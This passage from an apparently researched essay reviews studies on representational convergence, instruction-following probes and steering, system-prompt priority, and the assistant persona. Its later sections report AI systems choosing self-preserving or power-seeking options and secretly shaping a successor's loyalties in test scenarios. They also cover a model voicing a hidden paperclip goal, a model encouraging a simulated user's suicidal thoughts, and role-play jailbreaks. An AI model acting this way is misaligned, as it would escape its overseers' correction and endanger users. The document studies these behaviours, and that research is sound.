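Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, agree more about common words than rare ones. The disagreement shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is how often the word occurs, so a word four times as common had about half as much disagreement. Sampling error shrinks at the same rate as a sample grows, which suggests that the models are making noisy estimates of the same thing. That could be a feature of the world or of what people write online.

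This confound weakens evidence from agreement more than evidence from disagreement. Two models trained on much the same data might agree about fairness even if very different learners would not. But if the models disagree about love and freedom despite the shared data, learners with less in common would probably disagree at least as much. So Christian's results are stronger evidence against shared preferences than Mazeika's are for them.

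How much the confound matters also depends on the claim. Developers who build every assistant from human text may not care why the models share a concept, as long as they do. Wentworth's argument requires more than a shared concept, since learners that model people should reach the same concept even from different writing. The confound matters most for davidad's claim about independent minds.

### Learners with less in common

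Vision models that have never seen text are one step towards more diverse learners. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a single rotation, fitted on words, can carry other concept directions into vision models, including some trained on photographs without any text, and that the translated directions steered the vision models. Shared text can't fully explain this. However, even the models trained without text learned from human choices, because people chose what to photograph and sorted the images into categories for the ImageNet collection. Photographs also show abstract concepts such as fairness much less directly than they show objects such as dogs.

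In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn to predict what happens next in simple simulated settings, such as a maze or a piece of rope. Each predictor received its input from one of several fixed vision networks. During training, most predictors came to share more nearest neighbours with a reference predictor. When the researchers joined layers from two predictors with a small adapter, the combination still planned well in several cases.

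The predictor that used ResNet, an older kind of vision network, did not converge clearly with the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to its different architecture. It also planned worst in four of the five settings, so it may have learned less about them. Either way, prediction alone did not make every predictor converge. A maze also contains nobody whose values a predictor could learn, so it can't test whether models form the same concepts of value.

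*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used brain scans to compare language models with human brains. In most of them, researchers gave people and a model the same material and tested how well a linear map from the model's activity could predict the people's brain activity. Larger models generally gave better predictions. But when one team compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the larger models' advantage shrank or reversed. In another study, models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, predicted brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions. Little of this work concerns morality. One team trained models on moral reasoning or on scans of people making moral judgements, and neither kind of training consistently made the models more like brains.

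Brains differ from language models far more than Llama differs from Gemma. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so similarity between brains and language models may come from imitation rather than from both forming the same concepts independently.

A better test would use models trained on separate data. Researchers could pretrain one language model from scratch on Latin literature and another on classical Chinese literature. They could then fit a map between the two models using only words for physical things, such as rivers and horses, and check whether it matched "cruelty" in one model to its counterpart in the other. To rule out simpler explanations, they would need to compare the result with those from shuffled word pairs, untrained networks, and equally common words unrelated to morality. Both collections are small by modern standards, so the models would be weak and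 the results noisy.

Success would show that the two models share a concept of cruelty. To test for shared values, researchers would also have to compare how the two societies weighed, for example, loyalty to family against obedience to law, as the redundancy condition requires. Matching trade-offs might still reflect human biology, since people in both societies felt pain and raised children.

To test whether values are natural for minds in general, researchers would need to train models on data without people in it. They could simulate several worlds, each with artificial creatures that have different needs, and train a separate network to predict what happens in each one. They could then look for a representation of what a creature wants, or of one creature helping another, that carries over between the networks. A representation of helping seems more likely to carry over than any particular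 set of values, since creatures that want different things can still help one another.

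## Is instruction-following one thing inside a language model?

Herd treats instruction-following as a single concept that training can pick out. It might instead be a collection of habits, such as keeping to a word limit, replying in the right language and leaving out a forbidden word. In that case, a model might follow only the kinds of instruction that developers thought to include in training, whereas a single concept could extend to instructions unlike any in the training data.

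### Predicting whether a model will comply

Much of the evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity while leaving the model itself unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each number in a layer's activity (h₁, h₂ and so on) by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the probe's weights and the constant b until high scores go with one outcome and low scores with the other. The weights then define a direction in the model's activity. If the probe also predicts well on new cases, the activity contains information about the outcome in a simple form, although the model may not use it.

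Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for a direction in models' internal activity that predicts whether they will follow an instruction. They tested four models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on five kinds of instruction, such as including certain keywords or ending with a set sentence, and paired each kind with the same 100 writing tasks. They probed the activity after the prompt but before the first word of the reply.

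Each probe's score is how often it ranked a reply that complied above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. On new tasks with familiar kinds of instruction, the probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88. So before these models had written anything, their activity contained some information about whether they would comply.

The direction didn't carry over to new kinds of instruction, which weakens the case for a single internal sense of compliance. When Heo and colleagues left one kind out of the probe's training and tested the probe on it, the average score fell to between 0.50 and 0.56. Training on 25 kinds of instruction gave similar results. The researchers inferred that these models have no "global" direction for following instructions.

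Pushing the models' activity along the direction raised compliance by only two to six percentage points, though pushing it along random directions lowered compliance. The direction was more closely related to the wording of a prompt than to the difficulty of the instruction or the familiarity of the task, so it may partly reflect whether a prompt is phrased in a way the model handles well.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, got larger effects by computing a separate direction for each instruction. They ran a model on many requests, with and without an added instruction such as "format the output as JSON" (a standard layout for data), and took the average difference:

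v = average of (activity with the instruction − activity without it)

They then added a multiple of the vector v to the model's activity on new requests. When the prompt contained no formatting instruction, about 10% of replies happened to follow the relevant format, and adding the vector raised this to about 30%. Vectors for two instructions could work together, and vectors from a post-trained model also worked in its base model.

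These vectors seem to encode the content of an instruction rather than a willingness to obey it. The JSON vector made curly brackets more likely, and the vector for replying in Urdu did the same for words such as "Pakistan". The clearest case is the instruction to avoid a word. Adding its vector made the forbidden word *more* likely, whereas a vector for obedience should have made it less likely. Stolfo and colleagues therefore had to compute a vector for including the word and subtract it.

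### A general probe against nine specialists

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) tested more directly whether different instructions share a signal. Their nine tasks included writing a sentence of a given length, producing JSON, avoiding a word, keeping to a topic and writing in a formal style. For each task they trained specialist probes to distinguish replies that met the requirement from replies that didn't, and trained general probes on all nine tasks together. They studied three models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

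The general probes had a mean accuracy of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the model, while the specialists ranged from 0.60 to 0.84. The general probes did much worse than the best specialists, but only about 4 percentage points worse than the average specialist in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 7 in Gemma and 8 in Qwen, the smallest model. These means include layers and positions where no probe did well, so they understate what the best probes could do. At their best layers, the specialists still beat the general probes.

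The specialist probes mostly did poorly on one another's tasks. Some did better on related tasks, and Llama's topic probe scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on sentiment and word avoidance. The task groupings also differed between models. Counting characters was separate from all other tasks in Llama, but grouped with other formatting tasks in Gemma. If each model organizes its skills differently, that is weak evidence against convergence, though models of such different sizes might differ for other reasons.

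Rocchetti and Ferrara then removed the information that one probe relied on and checked whether another probe still worked. Suppose w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Subtracting the part of the activity h that lies along w gives

h′ = h − (w·h)w

If the probe used only the first of three numbers, for example, this would set that number to zero and leave the other two alone. A new probe might still find the same information in another direction, so the method trains one on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats until accuracy falls below 0.55. The damage to a second probe is

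drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 gives a drop of 0.5, because the probe has lost half of its advantage over guessing.

Removing the general probe's information barely affected most specialist probes, but Llama's topic probe depended noticeably on the information used for sentiment and for word avoidance. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models coordinate many skills to follow instructions and have no universal mechanism for checking constraints.

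The results support that conclusion about checking constraints, but they are weaker evidence about obeying them. The three models only read replies, which the researchers had collected in advance from four language models and from existing texts. A probe for length could succeed by detecting how long a sentence was, whether or not the model would write a sentence of that length when asked. The removal test measured damage to other probes, so it doesn't show whether a model would have stopped following instructions.

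The same design explains an apparent conflict with Heo's study. Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes were close to chance before the reply began and reached 0.85 to 0.95 as it went on. Rocchetti and Ferrara took this as evidence that models monitor constraints while writing and don't plan for them. But when a model has read only the prompt, its internal state can't indicate whether the ready-made reply that comes next will meet the requirement. In Heo's study the models wrote their own replies, and the probes could partly predict success in advance.

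### How a model represents what it has to do

Another way to test whether instruction-following is one thing is to specify the same task in two ways. A prompt can tell a model to name the capital of each country, or it can pair Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago and let the model infer the pattern. If the model had a single representation of the task, both prompts should produce it, much as either half of the evidence for a natural latent is enough to recover the latent.

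In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) identified the 20 attention heads that most increased the probability of the correct answer for each kind of prompt. An attention head is a component that moves information from one part of the text to another. The two sets of 20 had seven heads in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

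Most of the heads therefore differed, but the overlap was much larger than chance would produce. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share about 0.4 heads on average. Among the heads that both kinds of prompt used, those in later layers behaved more similarly across the two kinds. Davidson and colleagues describe the mechanisms as partly overlapping.

They also turned each set of heads into a vector that could make a model perform the task without being told to. Adding both the instruction vector and the example vector usually worked better than adding either alone. Some of this benefit may come from adding two vectors instead of one, since adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models.

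Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, found that instruction-following in OLMo-2 models has both a shared part and a specialized part. They gave each model an instruction and then a question, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym" followed by an adjective. The model formed a compact representation of the instruction at the end of the instruction, before reading the adjective. Copying this representation into a run that had no instruction made the right answer more likely.

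When each instruction was written in 200 versions, a linear probe could tell which task a version belonged to with more than 98% accuracy, even in base models. Different wordings of the same instruction therefore ended up close together, as they should if the model represents what the instruction asks for.

Several different instructions activated nearly the same heads in the early layers, but in later layers the active heads differed by task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the instruction's representation a "circuit selector" because it seems to determine which later components handle the question. They conclude that base models already form these representations but need post-training to use them as selectors. In the four-step argument, this means that pretraining supplies the representation and post-training links it to behaviour. They could trace the heads only in one-billion-parameter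 models, on short, simple instructions.

A shared early stage with specialized later ones is roughly what we should expect even if a model has a single concept of following instructions. Most people have one concept of a promise, though promises to arrive on time and to stay silent take different skills to keep. Similarly, a model needs different skills to write French and to count words, and finding those skills in different places isn't evidence for or against a single concept that uses them.

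A better test would hold the skill constant and vary the reason for using it. A model might write French because its user has asked for French, because the conversation is already in French, or because it is continuing a novel in which one character orders another to speak French. Researchers could train a probe to detect the first case and see whether it also works for instructions about length, tone and conduct. They could then remove the probe's direction while the model writes. If the model no longer followed any of these instructions but could still write French when continuing a French text, that would be good evidence for a single disposition to follow instructions. None of the experiments above separates the skill from the reason.

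### Instructions that go against a habit

Behavioural tests can separate skill from obedience more easily, by asking for something simple that the model has a reason not to do. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that compliance varied considerably with the type, number and position of constraints in the prompt. They tested five models with up to 20 constraints at once, so some failures may reflect the difficulty of satisfying so many.

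Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, used easier instructions. They asked Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give double the answer to a sum. Among the questions a model answered correctly under ordinary instructions, they measured how often it gave the same answer under the altered ones.

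On one reading test, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) gave the ordinary answer 95.7% of the time, while the largest (27 billion) did so 4.2% of the time. The failure rate followed a similar pattern for sentiment and most of the sums, but on one set of sums it rose from 5.2% in the 9-billion-parameter model to 17.7% in the largest.

This is a reason not to assume that findings from very small models apply to large ones. Three quite different instructions became easier to follow as the models grew, which also fits the idea that larger models have a more general ability to follow instructions. A more modest explanation is that the models had to answer without reasoning first, and a small model may have lacked the skill to find an answer and change it in a single step.

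Wording also mattered a lot for models of intermediate size. On financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model failed to reverse the sentiment 57% of the time on average, but the standard deviation across three wordings of the instruction was 47 percentage points. A model with a stable concept of what the user wanted shouldn't vary so much between instructions that mean the same thing.

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) creates a different kind of conflict. A user tells the model to give a certain reply, such as "USA", to every question in the conversation. The researchers then insert up to 50 turns in which the assistant replies "EU" instead, and ask one more question. A model that follows the instruction answers "USA", while one that continues the pattern answers "EU".

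One study tested 13 models at 12 conversation lengths and averaged each model's compliance across those lengths. A model that always obeyed after eight or fewer turns contrary to the instruction, and never after more, would score 50%. When the instruction required a fixed reply, average compliance ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, with a mean of 27%. When it required a full answer, for example in a particular language or style, the mean was 43%.

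The amount of variety in the replies seems to explain much of this difference. In a further test, three models had to label each question "science" or "humanities", and they did about as badly as with fixed replies. In another, the same models had to ignore the question and write varied facts about a set topic, and they did at least as well as on the translation and style tasks. So repeating a single word makes a pattern hard to break, even when the model has to process the question.

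Capability on standard benchmarks didn't significantly predict compliance with fixed replies. Qwen3 235B has more than three times as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B. Scale seems to help models override a familiar task much more reliably than it helps them resist a pattern in the conversation. If both abilities depended mainly on one disposition to follow instructions, the results should have been more alike.

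If following instructions means doing what the speaker meant, which is one of several ways to understand it, the test also has a weakness as a measure of obedience. The user has apparently received 50 wrong answers and kept asking questions without complaint, so a person in the assistant's position might reasonably conclude that the user no longer cared about the instruction.

### Values and reasoning

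The content of an instruction also affected compliance in Camassa and Shiller's test. On average, models complied against the opposite pattern 32% of the time when told to say "I love being helpful" and 18% of the time when told to say "I hate being helpful". Compliance differed similarly between saying that the earth is round (33%) and saying that it is flat (23%).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the largest gap. Across both pairs of sentences, it followed 87% of the instructions that agreed with its trained values or the facts, but only 6% of those that disagreed. When the instruction disagreed, the pattern it had to resist was the sentence that matched its values or the facts. So unless it often gave some third answer, it produced that sentence about nine times in ten, whichever sentence the user asked for. The 87% is therefore poor evidence that it was following instructions,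 because its values or knowledge would have led to the same reply.

This is a small example of the selection problem. Training can produce a model that usually does what users ask, but the model may comply partly because the requests match its own values. We can only tell whether it would comply regardless by giving it instructions that go against those values.

The effect was much less consistent when models wrote full answers. Camassa and Shiller asked them to express a liking or a dislike for helpfulness while answering other questions. On average, models followed the instruction to express liking only four percentage points more often than the instruction to express dislike. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was one point. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was 51 points more likely to follow the instruction to express dislike. Perhaps a model treats a full answer in an assigned voice as a performance,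 so its own values matter less. Whatever the reason, a model's score in one format is weak evidence of how its values and instructions interact in another.

Reasoning before answering greatly increased compliance in the two models tested with and without it. With fixed replies, average compliance rose from 17% (10% in the main comparison) to 64% in GPT-5.2 and from 2% to 68% in Hermes-4 70B. With full answers, it rose from 57% to 92% in GPT-5.2 and from 4% to 60% in Hermes-4 70B.

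This suggests that both models often had enough information to follow the instruction even when they didn't do so. Hermes-4 sometimes concluded in its reasoning that it should follow the instruction, then continued the pattern anyway. So representing an instruction correctly is partly separate from acting on it, as in Bigoulaeva's account of what post-training adds.

### Whose instruction wins

A system that follows instructions also has to determine whose instructions to follow. Many AI products begin with a system prompt, a message from the developer with rules that should take priority over anything the user asks. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow this priority by giving them simple contradictions, such as a system prompt that requires at least ten sentences and a user request for fewer than five.

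Six models from 2024 followed between 75% and 91% of such instructions when nothing contradicted them. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, they followed only the system prompt in 10% to 46% of cases on average. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt often helped, but GPT-4o, the best model on the simple prompts, still reached only 64%. Larger models weren't consistently better, and GPT-4o had a lower overall average than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

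The models also had preferences of their own, so they could favor the same one of two conflicting instructions whichever source it came from. They rarely pointed out the conflict, with rates ranging from 0.1% of replies for Qwen to about 20% for the larger Llama model. Even when they did point it out, they often followed the user.

Social cues influenced the models more than the system prompt did. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models obeyed the system prompt in 4% to 18% of cases where it conflicted with the user's message. When both instructions were in the user's message and were attributed to people of different standing, such as a CEO and an intern, or to a majority and a minority, the models followed the higher-standing person or the majority in 31% to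 61% of cases.

An earlier study, *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), suggests that the smaller Llama model handles these two kinds of conflict differently. Zeng trained probes on the model's activity just before it replied to predict which of two conflicting instructions it would follow. The probes worked well, but the direction for conflicts between system and user was distinct from the directions for authority, expertise and majority opinion, which were more alike. A single general representation of who was in charge should have produced similar directions in all four cases.

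Zeng also tried to make the model treat the system prompt more like a majority opinion, by adding a vector equal to the average difference in activity between the two kinds of conflict. In the examples tested, replies became shorter whether the system prompt or the user had asked for brevity. Zeng interpreted this as an increase in instruction-following, regardless of who gave the instruction. But the vector may simply have shortened replies, and random vectors sometimes had similar effects.

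The 2026 study found a more reliable way to change which instruction a model follows. For each attention head, the researchers estimated how much the words of each instruction contributed to the first word of the reply. In heads where the user's instruction contributed more than the system prompt's, they strengthened the stored information from the system prompt and weakened the information from the user. Obedience to the system prompt rose to between 70% and 92%. They also reversed the adjustment in the social conflicts, which cut obedience to the favoured source to between 8% and 23%.

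These models could therefore carry out the system prompt's instruction all along, but mostly failed to prioritize it. This supports treating the ability to carry out an instruction as separate from choosing whose instruction to carry out. It is weaker evidence that the models have a concept of a principal, because the researchers had to mark which words came from the higher-ranking source.

Geng's results come from old models, and developers have since trained models specifically to respect this order of priority. Zeng and colleagues mention several such methods from 2026. This training has to teach a model to rely on where an instruction comes from and give less weight to any source named in its text. The CEO in these experiments was only a word in the user's message, which an impostor could have typed just as easily.

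## Is the helpful assistant a well-described role in pretraining text?

A language model might learn instruction-following, helpfulness and honesty together if pretraining text already describes a character who has all three. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that AI assistants work roughly this way. In their account, a base model can simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. They leave open whether anything in the system besides the Assistant has goals.

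In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) also treats the Assistant as a character, but argues that developers invented it and left most of its personality undefined. If Marks and colleagues are right, post-training mostly has to select a role the model learned in pretraining. But if developers left the role mostly undefined, the model has to fill in the rest, perhaps from stories about murderous computers.

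### Why a model would reuse a character

Predicting text often requires modelling the people in it. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a base model has to track what each of them wants and knows. After training on enough stories, speeches and forum arguments, it has a general ability to simulate someone pursuing goals, which it can apply to a new character by changing the goals and beliefs.

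Post-training puts little pressure on the model to learn anything else. Nearly all the training examples are conversations between a user and an assistant, and a knowledgeable, decent person could have written most of the replies that developers reward. Neural networks also probably tend to adapt mechanisms they already have. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals instead of developing new ones from scratch.

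Some of the evidence comes from inside models. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version, and one study found that fewer than 1% of the features were new. Assistants also talk as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained a craving for sugar by citing "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer. This account would also explain why training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make an assistant behave badly in general.

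It remains unclear how much post-training teaches. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to acquire real skill at difficult chess puzzles. They expect much heavier post-training could make assistants less like characters from text.

A strict version of their view treats post-training as updating probabilities. The model begins with some probability for each character who might be speaking, and each training reply favours the characters who would be likely to give it. For two characters, A and B,

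odds of A after a reply = odds of A before × P(reply | A) / P(reply | B)

Suppose a helpful consultant starts out 1,000 times less likely than a sarcastic forum user, and the consultant is twice as likely as the forum user to write each training reply. After ten replies the two are about equally likely, and after twenty the consultant is about 1,000 times more likely.

Marks and colleagues think this version is too strong, but it shows what training may leave undecided. A consultant who would accept changes to their values and one who would resist them might answer a tax question identically. If so, the ratio is 1, and training on a million such answers would not change the odds set by pretraining.

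### How little it takes to get an assistant

A base model can act as a helpful assistant without further training. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic gave one a prompt containing fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. The most probable continuation after a new request was a helpful reply.

Fourteen conversations of 300 words each would come to about 25 kilobytes, less than a hundredth of the 3-megabyte program that Olmo3 needed for its best score on IFEval. It may therefore take much less information to pick out the role than to make a model follow exact instructions reliably. But the conversations also show what the role is, so a model that hadn't learned it in pretraining might still copy the pattern. This is therefore only moderate evidence that the model learned the role in pretraining.

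Training that never demonstrates the full behaviour is a better test. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on responses without the matching instructions, and the models still followed instructions. They also fine-tuned on instructions and responses from a single area, such as poetry, and the resulting model still wrote recipes on request. They infer that pretraining had already taught the models which responses go with which instructions.

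Hewitt and colleagues also wrote a simple rule-based language model by hand and combined it with a pretrained one by multiplying the two models' probabilities. The combined model also followed instructions. To see how simple rules could do this, suppose the pretrained model gives a 75% chance to a word that would begin another question and 25% to a word that would begin an answer, while the rules give them 10% and 90%. The products are 0.075 and 0.225, so the combined model begins an answer three times out of four.

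These results suggest that instruction-following is close to what base models already do, but they don't show that a character is involved. Answers often follow questions on the web, and a model could learn this pattern from recipe sites and exam papers without representing anyone who wants to help. That would also fit Heo and colleagues' finding no single internal signal for complying with instructions.

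Whether the model plays the assistant also depends heavily on formatting. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting, it wrote the rest of a computer file in which the sentence might have appeared instead of a poem. Post-training seems to have mainly changed how the model writes the assistant's side of a conversation, although post-trained models avoid some extremely harmful text in any format.

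### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character in models' internal activity. They had three post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester, a ghost and a hive. For each role they combined five prompts with 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work. They averaged the activity over the replies that another language model judged to be in character. They also averaged it over replies that each model gave as its ordinary self.

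Each role then corresponded to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the points differed most, then the next most important, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The first direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants.

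The ordinary Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. On a scale where the most extreme roles were at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the end of the first direction, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. This led the researchers to define a direction more directly:

Assistant Axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity in the other roles

Pushing a model along this axis changed its behavior. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was a language model. When researchers pushed it away from the Assistant, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

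Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis predates post-training by taking it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and adding it to the activations of the corresponding base models. When continuing phrases such as "My job is to", the altered models described supportive professions such as therapy and consulting more often than the unaltered base models did, and spiritual or religious purposes less often. After "I would describe myself as", they used more words such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant inherits mostly from helpful human characters and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

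This is the best evidence that developers didn't create the role from nothing. It doesn't show that base models represent the Assistant as a distinct character, since the researchers found the direction in post-trained models and then tested its effect in base models. Many directions would have had some effect there, but this one notably led to helpful professionals.

The axis may partly distinguish sober, explanatory writing from dramatic writing. The roles most similar to the Assistant include the generalist, the interpreter and the synthesizer, and the least similar include the poet and the fool. The axis isn't simply a measure of goodness or helpfulness, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, although a model playing the demon later gave more harmful answers.

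The first direction was very similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the roles' positions along it. The second was less similar, with a correlation of 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. The models' Assistants also differed in temperament. Traits close to Gemma's included "calm" and "methodical", while Llama's included "patient" and "diplomatic". So the developers seem to have produced the same broad kind of character with different details.

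The models could also drift away from the Assistant during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other language models pose as users. Requests for help with code or writing kept the target models near their usual position, while conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the AI's own nature moved them much further away. In one case, Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues could prevent much of this by setting a minimum position on the axis. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, h is the model's activity and τ is the minimum, the adjusted activity is

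h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

With τ = 5, a model at position 2 moves up to 5, and a model at position 6 stays where it is. The adjustment cut harmful replies to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four capability tests. Evidently, a model doesn't stay in the role just because it has learned it well, since it has learned many other characters equally well and a user can draw it towards them.

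### An invented character

Pretraining text covers therapists in detail, including their case notes, jokes, failed marriages and complaints about fees. Before chatbots, it described nobody who answered almost any question from anyone within seconds and then forgot the conversation. The description "helpful, harmless and honest" gives a model little information about what such a character wants or whether it minds being switched off.

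In follow-up comments on *the void*, nostalgebraist suggests that most of the noticeable qualities of current assistants come either from early, perhaps thoughtless, choices by developers or from models' attempts to fill in details that nobody had specified. Making the Assistant describe itself as a predictor of the next word made this underspecification worse. The description is circular, because what the character will say next depends on what it is like. Assistants also tend to describe their training as making something more compliant, which invites the idea that training suppresses an earlier, truer self.

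Fiction offers plenty of material for filling the gaps, but much of it is about menacing AIs such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Marks and colleagues agree with nostalgebraist about this. They began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock misaligned goal in stories about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. nostalgebraist considers the whole discussion of AI lopsided because people imagine its possible crimes in great detail but rarely describe the character they would like it to have.

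Text contains few examples of some traits developers want. Marks and colleagues mention being comfortable with being turned off or modified, being uncertain about one's own nature, working with many copies of oneself and having no lasting memory. Helpful professionals are poor examples of these traits. A good consultant follows the client's instructions and accepts criticism, but has never had to accept that the client might change the consultant's values.

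So pretraining text probably describes helpfulness and everyday instruction-following much better than corrigibility. This supports Harms's worry about learning corrigibility from human writing. Even if corrigibility is a simpler concept than human values, a shortage of examples could make it harder to learn.

In the discussion of nostalgebraist's essay, Richard Ngo replied that the blank starting point is not so unusual, because people also begin with vague identities. A child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and work it out over the years. But the child also has hunger, tiredness and loneliness to build an identity around. Chris Leong pointed out that developers now write detailed specifications of how their models should behave, which leaves the model less to fill in.

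A commenter on *the void* thought Claude might seem more coherent than other assistants because Anthropic's constitution describes it as a character with many traits. Marks and colleagues regard the constitution as an attempt to create a new kind of character, which suggests they find existing characters insufficient. The commenter also proposed an experiment in which developers train a model to play a real person, such as Abraham Lincoln, by rewarding whichever reply better fits what Lincoln wrote. If an invented assistant had problems that the Lincoln model lacked, the likely cause would be an incoherent description of the assistant.

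Longer specifications may not have solved the problem. nostalgebraist (2026), in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, reported that assistants seemed to become less coherent as they became more capable. Older models' writing seemed formulaic and perfunctory, while that of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 varied more and often changed direction suddenly. These are one reader's impressions, and a person with a settled character can also write in many ways. The uniformity of older models may have come more from narrow habits than from a well-defined character.

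### Adding stories about AI to pretraining

If models base the Assistant on what they have read about AI, changing what they read should change how the Assistant behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most documents about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, and the systems chose badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

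The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two options. The bad option usually offered some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like 2,671 of these scenarios, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would generalize. The base models chose the bad option at these rates:

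| Pretraining text | Scenarios similar to the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model that learned from ordinary text had only a weak preference for behaving well. This is roughly what nostalgebraist's account predicts, because ordinary text would leave the model with little idea of what an AI assistant does in such situations. The model's small size might also have made the questions hard to understand, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the model that saw good examples was just as small and chose badly only 6% of the time on unfamiliar scenarios. The model that saw good examples may have learned something fairly shallow, such as picking whichever option sounds more virtuous.

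Removing documents about AI helped, which suggests that existing writing about AI makes the default character worse. Adding good examples helped far more. Tice and colleagues point out that their good examples often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered text contains hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which reduced but did not eliminate the differences. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model given good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. In a comparison of timing, adding good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (15.2% against 13.2%).

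Bad examples had a less consistent effect. When Tice and colleagues added them throughout pretraining, the model behaved better after post-training than one trained on ordinary text, possibly because post-training can more easily suppress behaviour that a model already represents clearly. Bad examples made the finished assistant worse only when the researchers added them late. Marks and colleagues cite the study for the simpler claim that bad examples produce a worse assistant.

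### Whether post-training overwhelms the stories

Before this experiment, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in reply to nostalgebraist that post-training would overwhelm such effects. Hubinger imagined a model with only two possible characters, good and bad. More discussion of misaligned AI might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, but post-training would shift them far more. In the earlier example of the consultant and the forum user, two extra training replies would cancel a factor of four. Vivek Hebbar answered that real training doesn't update probabilities this neatly, so the argument reduces the worry by half at best.

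Tice and colleagues' results count against Hubinger's prediction, at least for modest post-training. Their safety examples mostly concerned users asking for toxic or dangerous material, while the test scenarios concerned deception and the pursuit of power. If good and bad characters respond to a request for dangerous material in the same way, training on such requests can't determine which of them the model will play when it has a chance to deceive its developers, so pretraining should still influence that choice. Developers of current assistants use far more post-training and can aim some of it at deception, which might remove this influence. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, and their tests asked it to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

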